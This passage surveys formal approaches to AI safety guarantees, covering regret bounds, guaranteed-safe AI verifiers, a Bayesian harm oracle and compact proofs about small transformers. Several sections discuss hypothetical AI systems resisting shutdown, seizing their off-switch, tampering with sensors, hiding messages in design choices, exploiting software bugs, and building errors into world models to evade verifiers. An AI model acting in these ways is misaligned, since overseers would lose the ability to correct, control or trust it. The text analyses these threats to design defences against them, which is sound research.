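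All these theorems concern the number of rounds the agent needs, not the time it takes to compute each decision. Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and it is an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve √T regret for multi-step tasks. They mention a polynomial-time algorithm that does so when the agent can see the adversary's choices, but that assumption makes little sense if the adversary stands for the parts of the world that the agent can't model.

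Traps also remain a problem. In the multi-step theorem, the world starts afresh with each episode. In the single-decision setting, a mistake may affect later rounds, but only within the limits set by the true hypothesis. If one mistake could make all later rewards zero, a true hypothesis has to allow for zero rewards, so it guarantees nothing.

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems without states. In their main test, one of two options gives a reward 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. In a "risky" world, the better option also carries a small chance of a catastrophic loss of 1,000. The researchers made 99 percent of the worlds risky and gave a Bayesian agent a prior that only 1 percent were. It suffered a catastrophe in 65 percent of runs, with a median regret of 610. The infra-Bayesian agent, which did not assign a probability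 to the world being risky, suffered a catastrophe in 4 percent of runs and had a median regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

When 99 percent of the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent avoided every catastrophe but had a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian with the correct prior. The options differ by 0.4 per round on average, so a regret of 39.6 is what an agent accumulates by taking the worse one 99 times. Its regret still grows in proportion to time. A better algorithm could hardly avoid this, because the only way to discover that the world is safe is to try the option that may be catastrophic. The experiment is good evidence that the agent's caution works as intended, and also that it can add a lot of regret.

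### Regret under the user's own goals

All of these bounds assume that the reward is correct. Sets of distributions protect an agent from a wrong model of the world, but if the reward is wrong, low regret means the agent is good at pursuing the wrong goal. Kosoy's approach to alignment is to measure regret by the user's utility function U, which the agent doesn't know and has to infer.

No agent can do this without evidence about the user. As with the two drugs, a policy's regrets under U and −U add up to a fixed amount, the difference between the best and the worst that any policy could achieve. An agent that can't tell which of the two is correct must therefore do badly under at least one. So every theorem of this kind needs an assumption about how the user's answers or behavior relate to U.

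In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024), an agent chooses among N options on behalf of a person. It doesn't know the options' outcomes or the person's preferences, and it never sees its own reward, but it can ask the person questions, each of which reduces the reward by 1. An agent that asks once every hundred steps forever has a regret of at least T/100 after T steps. An agent that explores for a fixed time and then stops learning also has regret that grows in proportion to T, because there is always some chance that it missed the best option, and it never finds out. Jeon and Van Roy compare this second approach to the way developers train a model on human feedback and then deploy it. Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, does no better. Asking a question always lowers the immediate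 reward, so it is never the best action, and the agent never asks. Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret grows more slowly than T for an agent that weighs what it would learn from each action against the reward it would give up. But this is a toy problem, and the agent starts with a correct prior over the person's preferences.

An agent that can only watch may learn less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees the actions of someone still learning what is best for them. If that person's regret grows more slowly than T, the observer can do almost as well by copying their last action. But no method can always recover how much the person values the alternatives, because someone who has settled on the best option no longer reveals whether the others are slightly worse or disastrous. An assistant would need to know this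 if the best option became unavailable. The observer can recover the values if the person keeps making mistakes in a regular way, choosing better options more often but never exclusively.

Users also have beliefs, and both their beliefs and their preferences change. Kosoy's "dynamically subjective" regret allows for this by judging each of the agent's actions by what the user believes and wants when the agent acts. If a doctor learns in June that a drug damages the kidneys, the doctor's old beliefs apply to the prescriptions an AI system wrote in May, and the new beliefs to those it writes in July. The total regret is the sum of the losses at each step. A helpful action therefore counts against the system if the user mistakenly expects it to do harm.

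Kosoy acknowledges a serious weakness in the bound. It still requires a form of realizability, because it assumes that the agent's prior can accurately model the user's beliefs. If those beliefs are too complex for the agent, the bound guarantees nothing. An agent of intermediate ability might then be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not understand the user well enough to know that it shouldn't.

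As a remedy, she proposes a second condition that limits how dangerous the agent is, even when it can't model the user. The definition compares two scenarios around some event S, such as the arrival of a better AI system. In the first, a safe baseline policy runs until S, and in the second, the agent does. After S, both scenarios switch to the policy that is best from the user's point of view. The agent's dangerousness is the expected utility of the first scenario minus that of the second, so an agent with a dangerousness of zero or less does no worse than the baseline. The comparison includes what happens after S because an agent could leave the present intact while destroying opportunities that the better system would have used.

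Kosoy thinks such a limit may be achievable, since an agent can test its predictions of the user's answers on a random sample of questions, much as in the rule of three, and fall back on the baseline if the predictions fail. But she also sees a reason for doubt, because however well the agent predicts an answer, it can't be certain in the worst case that the user would stand by that answer after hearing a good rebuttal.

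In 2021 she suggested a related standard, the Hippocratic principle, under which an AI system should not leave things worse, in the user's estimation, than if the user had worked alone. Byrnes describes an algorithm designed to meet it. Suppose the user correctly believes that her own plans for the next hour carry at most a 1 percent risk of disaster. The AI system predicts what plans she might follow, draws five of them at random, and carries out the one it expects her to approve of most in hindsight. Even if it always chose a disastrous plan when one came up, the risk would be at most 5 percent. The system takes over only if it can show that the expected benefit outweighs this extra risk. The method relies on the user's judgment of her own risks and on a limit to the system's prediction errors.

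### Does a high score imply corrigibility?

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. Kosoy's program would establish corrigibility indirectly, through a proof that doesn't have to mention off-switches. If the objective expresses what the user wants, a system that seizes control of its off-switch gets a very low score. A regret bound shows that the system's score will be close to the best possible, so the system won't seize the switch.

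Byrnes suspects that this indirect argument for corrigibility hides the difficulty, because whenever he considers an algorithm that might plausibly reach human-level ability, making it provably corrigible looks very hard. He thinks the difficulty lies in proving the regret bound. A system that invents new concepts as well as people do will probably have to direct its own thinking by setting itself subgoals, planning what to study, and learning which lines of thought are useful. Such a system may discover that controlling its off-switch would help it think. If only some special feature of the algorithm prevents this, no one can prove a good regret bound for algorithms without the feature, and a proof for algorithms with it must show why it works. Byrnes therefore expects that any such proof would have to address the alignment problems explicitly.

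Kosoy replied with a comparison to cryptography, where a security theorem shows that a protocol withstands every attack its assumptions cover, including attacks nobody has thought of. Proving such theorems takes a lot of hard work, and some of their assumptions remain unproved. She also denied that her framework leaves out systems with goals of their own. In a Bayesian agent, they appear as malign hypotheses in the prior, which might predict accurately for a while to mislead the agent later. She agreed that advanced systems will need to direct their own thinking, and said she was trying to formalize this. She stressed that she was proposing a standard for algorithms to meet and had no particular type in mind.

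The two mostly disagree about whether anyone can prove the bound. If someone proved it for the algorithm that actually runs, and for the whole time it runs, the indirect argument would work even against a system that behaved well only until it had the chance to misbehave. I think the comparison with cryptography is right about this. It is less helpful on whether such a proof is possible, because nobody can yet write down what a neural network has learned the way cryptographers can write down every step of their protocols.

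The bound would also have to be small. Suppose the objective subtracts 1 point for every day that a system ignores an order to shut down. A regret bound of 152, like the one for 100 advisers, would allow the system to resist for up to 152 days. The bound would still rule out resistance that does permanent damage if the objective penalizes that damage heavily enough.

Even a tight bound only covers what the system does through its intended output. A program might exploit a bug in the operating system to send messages over the internet, and the theorem's definition of an action wouldn't include this. Kosoy has suggested running the system under homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting them, but this is far too slow to be practical.

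## What does a certificate relative to a world model establish?

Kosoy's theorems cover only what an agent does through its intended output. Guaranteed-safe AI aims to cover the effects of that output on the world. It treats the AI system as a black box that may be untrustworthy, and puts a checking procedure between the system and the world. In the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give, a guaranteed-safe system has a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components:

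- The *world model* describes what would happen as a result of each output.
- The *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* determines how well the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

A policy π chooses the system's actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, so it can leave some probabilities unspecified, as the hypotheses of infra-Bayesianism do. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, for example above 0.999999.

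The definition adds two conditions. The specification should reflect the risks that society accepts, ideally after public deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. A model that omits a drug's effect on the kidneys violates the second condition, but the omission can't be detected from the mathematics alone.

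Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs. It might show that a system never prescribes more than 50 milligrams of a drug. To show that no patient dies of a prescription, it needs a model of the drug's effects. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that modeling the world will often be easier than understanding the AI system, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They acknowledge that this may not be true in every domain.

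### Three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardized tests |
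| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomized tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Formal logic, with neural networks to recognize human concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
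| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known rate of coverage |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

A high level on one scale can't make up for a low level on another. A Level 9 proof relative to a Level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator, which may assign high confidence to wrong predictions in new situations. A single system can also mix levels, for instance by modeling its sensors exactly and the people around it much more loosely.

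The first five verifier levels are increasingly thorough kinds of testing, and the higher levels add guarantees. Suppose a system has a million possible inputs, one of which leads to disaster.

- At Level 6, the verifier samples inputs in a way that would eventually cover them all. If someone stops it after a day, nobody knows how much it has missed.
- At Level 8, there is a formula for how much the verifier has covered by a given time. If it draws inputs uniformly at random, it will have missed about 50,000 of them after three million draws and about 45 after ten million.
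- At Level 9, the verifier has a proved upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero. It might get this by reasoning about all the inputs at once, for instance by proving that the last line of the program caps every dose.

Covering the possible word sequences is infeasible for a language model, because there are 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. A Level 8 formula would therefore show that practically everything remained to be checked. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need Level 8 or higher, although their definition also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the framework, concedes that nobody can rely on an estimate with only this limiting guarantee at any particular time, because the search may have missed a whole type of failure.

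Level 10 may be unnecessary for formal proofs. A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof of any length, so people only have to understand the checker and the statement proved.

### A car that can always stop

One example in the framework paper is a self-driving car. Its specification is a ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller core that must hold even in unexpected conditions. Its world model covers the car, the road, the weather and other road users. A much simpler version with one rule shows how the components work together.

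Suppose the specification is that the car never hits a stationary obstacle. The world model assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle on the road ahead, and that the brakes take effect within half a second and then slow the car by at least 5 meters per second every second. These braking figures are bounds, so the model can be true without predicting the exact braking force. From a speed of v meters per second, the car needs at most 0.5v + v²/10 meters to stop, which is 30 meters at 15 meters per second (54 kilometers per hour).

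A neural network drives a car, and nobody can predict its actions. It proposes an action ten times a second. A verifier works out the worst position and speed the car could have a tenth of a second later, and approves the action only if the car could still stop in time from that state. Otherwise, a simple backup controller brakes.

The proof is by induction. The car starts out able to stop, and every approved action leaves it able to stop. When the verifier rejects an action, the backup controller can still stop the car, as the previous check established. So if the model is right, the car never hits a stationary obstacle, whatever the network proposes. The reply to critics describes such designs as black-box simplex architectures. Their advantage is that the verifier only has to check a step or two ahead, without analyzing the network.

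The proof fails if the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, so a run-time monitor compares each braking maneuver with the model. Suppose it rains and the monitor measures a deceleration of only 4 meters per second squared. The car now needs up to 36 meters to stop from 15 meters per second, so a 30-meter gap is no longer enough. The monitor switches to a more cautious model in which the deceleration may be as low as 2. With 30 meters of clear road ahead, the car may go no faster than 10 meters per second.

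The monitor can only detect a false assumption from its effects. If the car first encounters ice when it has to brake for an obstacle, the crash is the first evidence of the ice. This is a trap, like the choice between two unlabeled drugs. Monitoring helps with errors that have small effects before they become dangerous, such as when the car brakes gently on the same ice a minute earlier.

### How wrong may the model be?

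Dalrymple and colleagues include a simple allowance for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that a policy is safe for n steps relative to the model. Then the policy is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this is about 0.905, so the risk may be as high as 9.5 percent even with a perfect proof.

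The formula multiplies the chances of getting through each step without an error, so ε has to limit the chance of an error at each step *given no earlier errors*. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the worst case is that no two errors happen in the same run. The chance of at least one error is then nε, or 10 percent. This is close to the formula's 9.5 percent, but over 10,000 steps the formula still gives a 0.37 chance of no errors, while nε reaches 1, which leaves no guarantee. Errors that tend to occur together are less of a problem because they leave more runs without any.

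The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, since it counts every error as a failure and many errors do no harm. But it also assumes that ε stays small for the actions the AI system chooses. A system that searches thousands of plans for one the verifier approves may find a plan that passes only because the model is wrong about it. An error rate measured on ordinary plans would not apply to such a plan.

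The value of ε also needs evidence. If it comes from testing, the rule of three applies to the model. Showing that ε is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 independent observations without an error. To keep the total risk over 1,000 steps below one in a million, ε has to be about one in a billion, which takes three billion observations. Guaranteed-safe AI therefore avoids the need for so many observations only where something other than testing supports the model, such as well-established physics or a wide safety margin. However, many AI systems can share one model, so the model's developers need to gather the evidence only once.

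Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. This makes each proof easier, and the formula gives 0.999 for a period of ten steps. Over a hundred such periods, the figure falls back to 0.905 unless people use the pauses to find and correct errors in the model.

### A bound from many theories

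For much of the world, nobody can write a single model that deserves this much trust. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a verifier that uses many possible models, called theories, to estimate the risk of each proposed action just before the agent takes it. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If most of the theories disagree with it, their average risk estimate may be far too low. The highest estimate is never lower than the correct one, but a large set of theories will nearly always include one that predicts disaster. The verifier therefore has to exclude implausible theories without excluding the true one.

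The verifier ranks the theories by posterior probability, which is their probability given the data so far. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max over remaining theories τ of P(harm | τ).

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this inequality holds for every action at every time.

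Data generated by the true theory rarely lower that theory's posterior by much. The proof uses the fact that the reciprocal of this posterior never increases on average, so the probability that the posterior ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. While the posterior stays above that level, it exceeds α, so the verifier keeps the true theory.

Suppose there are 100 theories, all equally likely at first, and δ is 0.05. Then α has to be just below 0.0005. The data have since ruled out all but three theories, whose posteriors are 95, 4.9 and 0.1 percent. Under these theories, the chance that an action causes harm is 0.1, 2 and 90 percent respectively. The average risk, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.3 percent. But the verifier has to use 90 percent, because the third theory's posterior of 0.1 percent is above the cutoff of 0.05 percent. If further data push that posterior below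 the cutoff, the verifier can use 2 percent instead.

This theorem allows the data to depend on what the agent has done, and it holds from the first step. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent data from an unchanging source. After enough data, the verifier can consult only the theory with the highest product of posterior and predicted risk. This second result doesn't specify how much data is needed.

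Both results assume realizability, meaning that the true theory has a prior above zero. The first also has the demanding requirement that someone know how large that prior is in order to choose α. If theories are computer programs and each extra bit of length halves the prior, a true theory of 1,000 bits has a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹. With α below that, the verifier would keep almost every theory that the data had not strictly ruled out, and some of them would predict disaster for any action. If the true theory is missing, the verifier will settle on the theories closest to it when the data are independent. But a theory can predict most of the data well and still be wrong about harm, much as the agent with two hypotheses about a coin kept buying tickets at a loss.

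Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a game in which an agent chooses among ten options for up to 25 rounds. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 theories. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game "explodes" and ends, so the most profitable options are also the most dangerous. With α close to 0, the verifier rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. In between, the method did about as well as averaging the theories' forecasts. The theorem gives a guarantee in this game only when α is below 1/1,024, and at such values the agent could do hardly anything. When α was large, the verifier usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion.

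The game also shows that limiting the risk of each action is not enough. Even when using the true theory, a verifier that allowed actions with up to a 10 percent risk of death let the agent die often. If every action carried a 10 percent risk, the agent would have a 93 percent chance of dying within 25 rounds.

The method may have an advantage against an agent that tampers with the evidence. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs, and another predicts when the sensors *record* harm. As long as the sensors work, the two theories make the same predictions, so no data can distinguish them. With a small enough α, the verifier keeps both, and if the first theory counts tampering with the sensors as harm, the verifier can block the agent's first attempt to tamper. A verifier that averaged over the theories might allow that attempt if the second theory had a much larger prior.

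Nobody can compute the exact posteriors for realistic theories, so Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate them. They list the resulting errors as an open problem, including the possibility that the agent learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. The theorem does not cover these errors, although a guarantee should exclude this kind of failure.

### Is the world too complex to model?

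Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't guarantee anything about the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that its landing software had no internal flaws that would make it fail. This didn't guarantee a successful landing, or even rule out a failure caused by a defective transistor in the onboard computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk.

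Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson considers the framework paper's proposal for a system that would approve a DNA sequence for synthesis only if the risk of harmful uses was provably low. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, which was about the limit of what was possible. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to do its damage. Simulating that would also require data about the body's initial state. A team at Google spent years mapping one millionth of a human brain, and the map takes up 1.4 petabytes.

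The reply to critics accepts that no model matches the world exactly, but denies that a guarantee requires this. The model only has to be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning it allows for everything that can happen, and perhaps more. To show that a machine won't overheat, it is enough to know that its temperature stays below 50 degrees. Similarly, the reply argues that you don't have to simulate a body to show that a virus can't infect people. One could check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, modeling a patch of membrane with a radius of 100 nanometers for each pair. If no pair lets the virus into a cell, the virus is safe. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

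This is a good answer to the demand for whole-body simulation, but it works by narrowing the specification. Dickson had pointed out that DNA can also do harm if someone inserts it directly into a human cell. The test for viral entry doesn't cover that, a gene for a toxin, or a virus that kills crops. Each additional route to harm needs its own conservative model, and someone has to think of the route first.

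In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who developed a widely used software-testing tool, says of the framework that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." Its advocates still have to convince people that the model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Commenting under the reply, he added that advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is important. He thinks run-time monitoring is an excellent idea, but sees it as a sign that nobody really believes in the guarantee. This last point is weaker, because people who believe a guarantee that depends on assumptions still have good reason to monitor those assumptions.

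Dalrymple and colleagues give a more ambitious answer to the problem of complexity, arguing that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, the world must be predictable enough for people to build adequate models of it. But an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the verifier's model has to be accurate for every plan the verifier approves. An AI system may also predict the world in a way that no human can audit. In the online discussion of their paper, a defender of the framework argues more modestly that the model needs to predict only the variables in the specification, and only for outputs the system might produce. This makes the task much easier for a power grid but hardly any easier for a chatbot, whose words may influence anything its users do.

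The reply itself excludes chatbots, on the grounds that natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. It recommends the approach for fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains.

### Is harm too vague to specify?

The framework paper defines harm in terms of cause and effect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 1 and a patient with a certain illness normally ends up at 0.7. If drug A leaves the patient at 0.4 and drug B would have led to 0.8, prescribing A causes harm. The definition is precise, but someone still has to supply the values, the default and a model of what would have happened otherwise, which Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is very difficult.

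Their main response is that a safety specification only has to describe which states a system must avoid, not everything that people want. It can also be easier to write a specification for a whole system than for its parts. Nobody has a formal definition of what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly in a camera image, but "the car does not hit anything" is easy to formalize. In the car example above, the verifier checks an even simpler property, that the backup controller can still stop the car in time.

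In the discussion under Dickson's post, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, argues that engineers can design systems so that their safety is easy to prove. This is his answer to the common objection that no procedure can verify arbitrary software, since engineers don't need one that does. The same answer applies to Robin Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, which argues that safety by specification faces fundamental limits, partly because even simple forms of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete. NP-completeness means that probably no fast method works in every case, but engineers can choose easier cases.

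A commenter replied to Omohundro that it is possible to prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, because that is a property of the program. It is harder to prove that the program never sends an innocent-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet, because the specification would have to describe every way in which anything else might break. Omohundro proposed protecting the server instead, by proving that no attacker in a specified class can make it leak its keys. This replaces an open-ended specification with a limited one, but it has to be done for every system worth protecting. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI system could build its own infrastructure somewhere else, a problem Omohundro called "potentially huge."

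An untrusted AI system might also exploit whatever the specification leaves open, for example by hiding a message in its choice among equally good, correct designs. The reply to critics suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only supply that solution or decline. Most engineering problems have more than one solution, and for these the reply proposes limiting how much information the choice can carry.

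### What cheap proofs change

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues still considered proof a major obstacle, since proving even simple properties of software took a great deal of highly specialized work. AI systems have since become much better at this work. According to the reply to critics, the success rate of automated provers on miniF2F, a set of formalized competition problems, rose from 26 to 63 percent in about a year. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof wrote computer-checked solutions to three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

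In both cases, people had already written down the statements to be proved, but nobody has written the theorem that a safe power grid should satisfy. If a neural network controls the grid, a proof of the usual kind may also be out of reach. Ammann therefore places some hope in certificates that are hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves like energy in a pendulum with friction. If it is zero only at the desired state and falls at every step toward zero, the system must settle there. A neural network can learn a candidate function, and a checker then only has to confirm that it always falls.

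As proofs become easier to produce, the specification and the world model become the main limits. For ordinary software, the specification is usually the harder part, because people can describe the software's digital surroundings exactly. For physical machines, the world model matters more. An open-ended assistant has neither a specification nor a world model.

The reply to critics describes AI assistants that would propose parts of a world model or find surprising consequences of a specification, much as coding assistants already help programmers. People can safely use a proof from an AI system they don't trust, because a small, trusted program can reject the proof if it is false. No such program exists for world models, so people have to examine a model from that system themselves or test it against reality. The reply therefore opposes fully automating the modeling, since a scheming AI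 system could build errors into the model.

### Why ARIA changed its aim

When ARIA, the British research agency, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024, it planned to fund specialized AI systems for this work. It stopped that part of the programme in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that each new general-purpose model over the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought such models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and that ARIA would probably have selected no team. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for the specialized systems to tools for writing, storing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

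The programme also changed direction for a political reason. It originally planned to show that AI could be valuable in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifier. According to Ammann's thesis of May 2026, timely international agreement on this has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI instead.

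The programme's first target is cybersecurity. A decade ago the American defense research agency DARPA showed that formally verified software on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers. But the work needed for a proof grew quickly with the size of the system, and Ammann expects AI to change that. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. The programme hopes to move on to hardware, medical devices and the control of energy networks. It also includes climate and epidemic models, where the causes are too uncertain to prove a model correct and the goal may be only to show that it is consistent.

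Most of these targets are things that AI systems make or help to run, and none is a general-purpose AI system. The framework never required proofs about the weights of large models. A certificate for the firewall might establish that no message without a valid key gets through, assuming that the hardware works as modeled and that attackers can't forge keys. This guarantee would hold even if the AI system that wrote the code had intended to leave a way in, but it wouldn't cover what that system does on any other task.

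## What does a compact proof about a trained network show?

A compact proof depends on how a trained network works internally, whereas guaranteed-safe AI can treat an AI system as a black box. To prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy without checking every input, researchers first reverse-engineer it, which is called mechanistic interpretability. They then use what they learn to deal with many inputs at once.

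For a network M and a distribution D over inputs x, the theorem has the form

average over x drawn from D of score(M(x)) ≥ b,

where the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Gross and colleagues divide the proof into a program and an argument. The program takes the weights and computes b. The argument, which they wrote on paper, shows that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever weights the program receives. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in one run of the program. The time people spend studying the network doesn't count.

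Some valid programs require no understanding of the network. A program that always returns 0 takes almost no computation, and one that runs the network on every input returns the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. Running the network on half of the inputs can prove a lower bound on accuracy of at most 50 percent. Understanding the network is useful if it gives a better bound than these programs do for the same amount of computation.

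### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained small networks to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences. The networks are transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but they have only one layer and no further processing after the attention mechanism. This mechanism scores each of the four numbers, converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, and combines information from the numbers in those proportions. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5 percent of the sequences. The networks averaged 99.92 percent accuracy on all sequences.

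All the networks use much the same method, attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. Given 12, 50, 7 and 49, a typical network gives about 77 percent of its attention to 50, 23 percent to 49 and practically none to the others, so 50 gets the highest output. The order of the numbers has little effect, and neither does a direct path from the last number to the output that bypasses attention.

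### From single inputs to groups of inputs

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences, which takes about 140 trillion (2⁴⁷) operations. Each number added to the sequence multiplies the cases by 64.

The next proof is called cubic because its cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, here 64. It works as follows:

1. The program computes tables of how much attention each number attracts and how it affects the output.
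2. It considers only sequences with at most three different numbers, namely the largest, the last and one other. A convexity argument extends the result to all other sequences. For example, the sequence 12, 7, 50, 30 has the largest number 50 and the last number 30. If the network answers correctly whenever copies of 12 alone or of 7 alone fill the remaining places, it also answers correctly when both appear.
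3. For each combination, the program assumes the worst possible order.
4. It counts the sequences for which the network must still be right.

This proof relies mainly on the fact that the network gets its answer by attending to one number, so the program can treat everything else as a source of error. On average, the program proves an accuracy of 95.3 percent with 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force.

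A sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of three numbers. Instead, it groups all numbers that are at least some gap below the largest and assumes the worst about the group. It counts any sequence with a smaller number closer to the largest than that gap as an error. With a gap of 5 throughout, this alone would keep the bound from exceeding (60/64)⁴, or 77 percent.

The program also has to combine quantities whose worst cases can't occur together. Suppose one quantity is 10 when the largest number is even and −10 when it is odd, and a second quantity is always the negative of the first. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average part of one quantity into the other before taking the minimums. Without this step, the average sub-cubic bound falls from 70 to 35 percent.

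The program can make its computation grow even more slowly by replacing a full table with a simple pattern and a limit on the remaining error. For attention, the pattern is that larger numbers receive more of it, whatever the last number is. Varying such choices gives 100 sub-cubic strategies, or 102 strategies including the brute-force and cubic proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for the main types.

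| Proof | Accuracy bound | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simple pattern for attention | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Simple pattern for the direct path | 63.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Simple patterns for both | 61.0% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Cheapest treatment of attention | 31.6% | 2²¹ | 2¹² |
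| Cheapest treatment of both | 28.3% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

At this network size, checking any of the last five proofs takes practically as much computation as checking the basic sub-cubic one. With the last five, however, the computation needed for some components would grow more slowly as the network got larger. The researchers found no similar shortcut for the copying mechanism.

The cubic proof also works on longer sequences. For 20 numbers, brute force would take 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or roughly 10²¹ times the computation that trained GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and gives an average bound of 88.4 percent.

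### What a bound of 95 percent covers

The cubic bound applies to one set of network weights and to sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63, all equally likely. Besides bounding average accuracy, it guarantees that the network is correct on every sequence the program counts as correct. For a typical network, about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences remain uncounted, and the network gets only about 13,000 of these wrong. Someone who expects a different mix of sequences can reweight the cases and keep the same proof strategy, but if all the expected sequences are among the uncounted ones, the bound is zero. The bound also needs an allowance for rounding errors, which Gross and colleagues left to later work.

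Testing gives a much closer estimate of average accuracy than a proof does. Running one of these networks on 10,000 random sequences takes well under a second and estimates its accuracy to within about 0.1 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross gave the podcast host Daniel Filan two reasons for wanting proofs anyway. A proof has to deal with rare cases that a sample would miss. It also gives a powerful AI system a target that it can't meet by cheating. People may find it hard to tell whether such a system's explanation of a network is true or only plausible, but they can check a proof and measure its length and the tightness of its bound.

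### Do better explanations give better proofs?

Gross and colleagues report that shorter proofs need more understanding of the network. They measure how much a proof leaves unexplained by counting the values someone would have to look up to describe the network's behavior, assuming the explanation is right. Brute force leaves 2³⁰ such values, one for each of the 64 possible answers to each of the 16.8 million sequences. The cubic proof leaves about 2¹⁴, roughly the number of entries in its tables. Across the proof strategies, proofs that leave fewer values unexplained tend to be shorter. The clearest drop in both is from brute force to the cubic proof, since the sub-cubic proofs all have similar lengths and counts.

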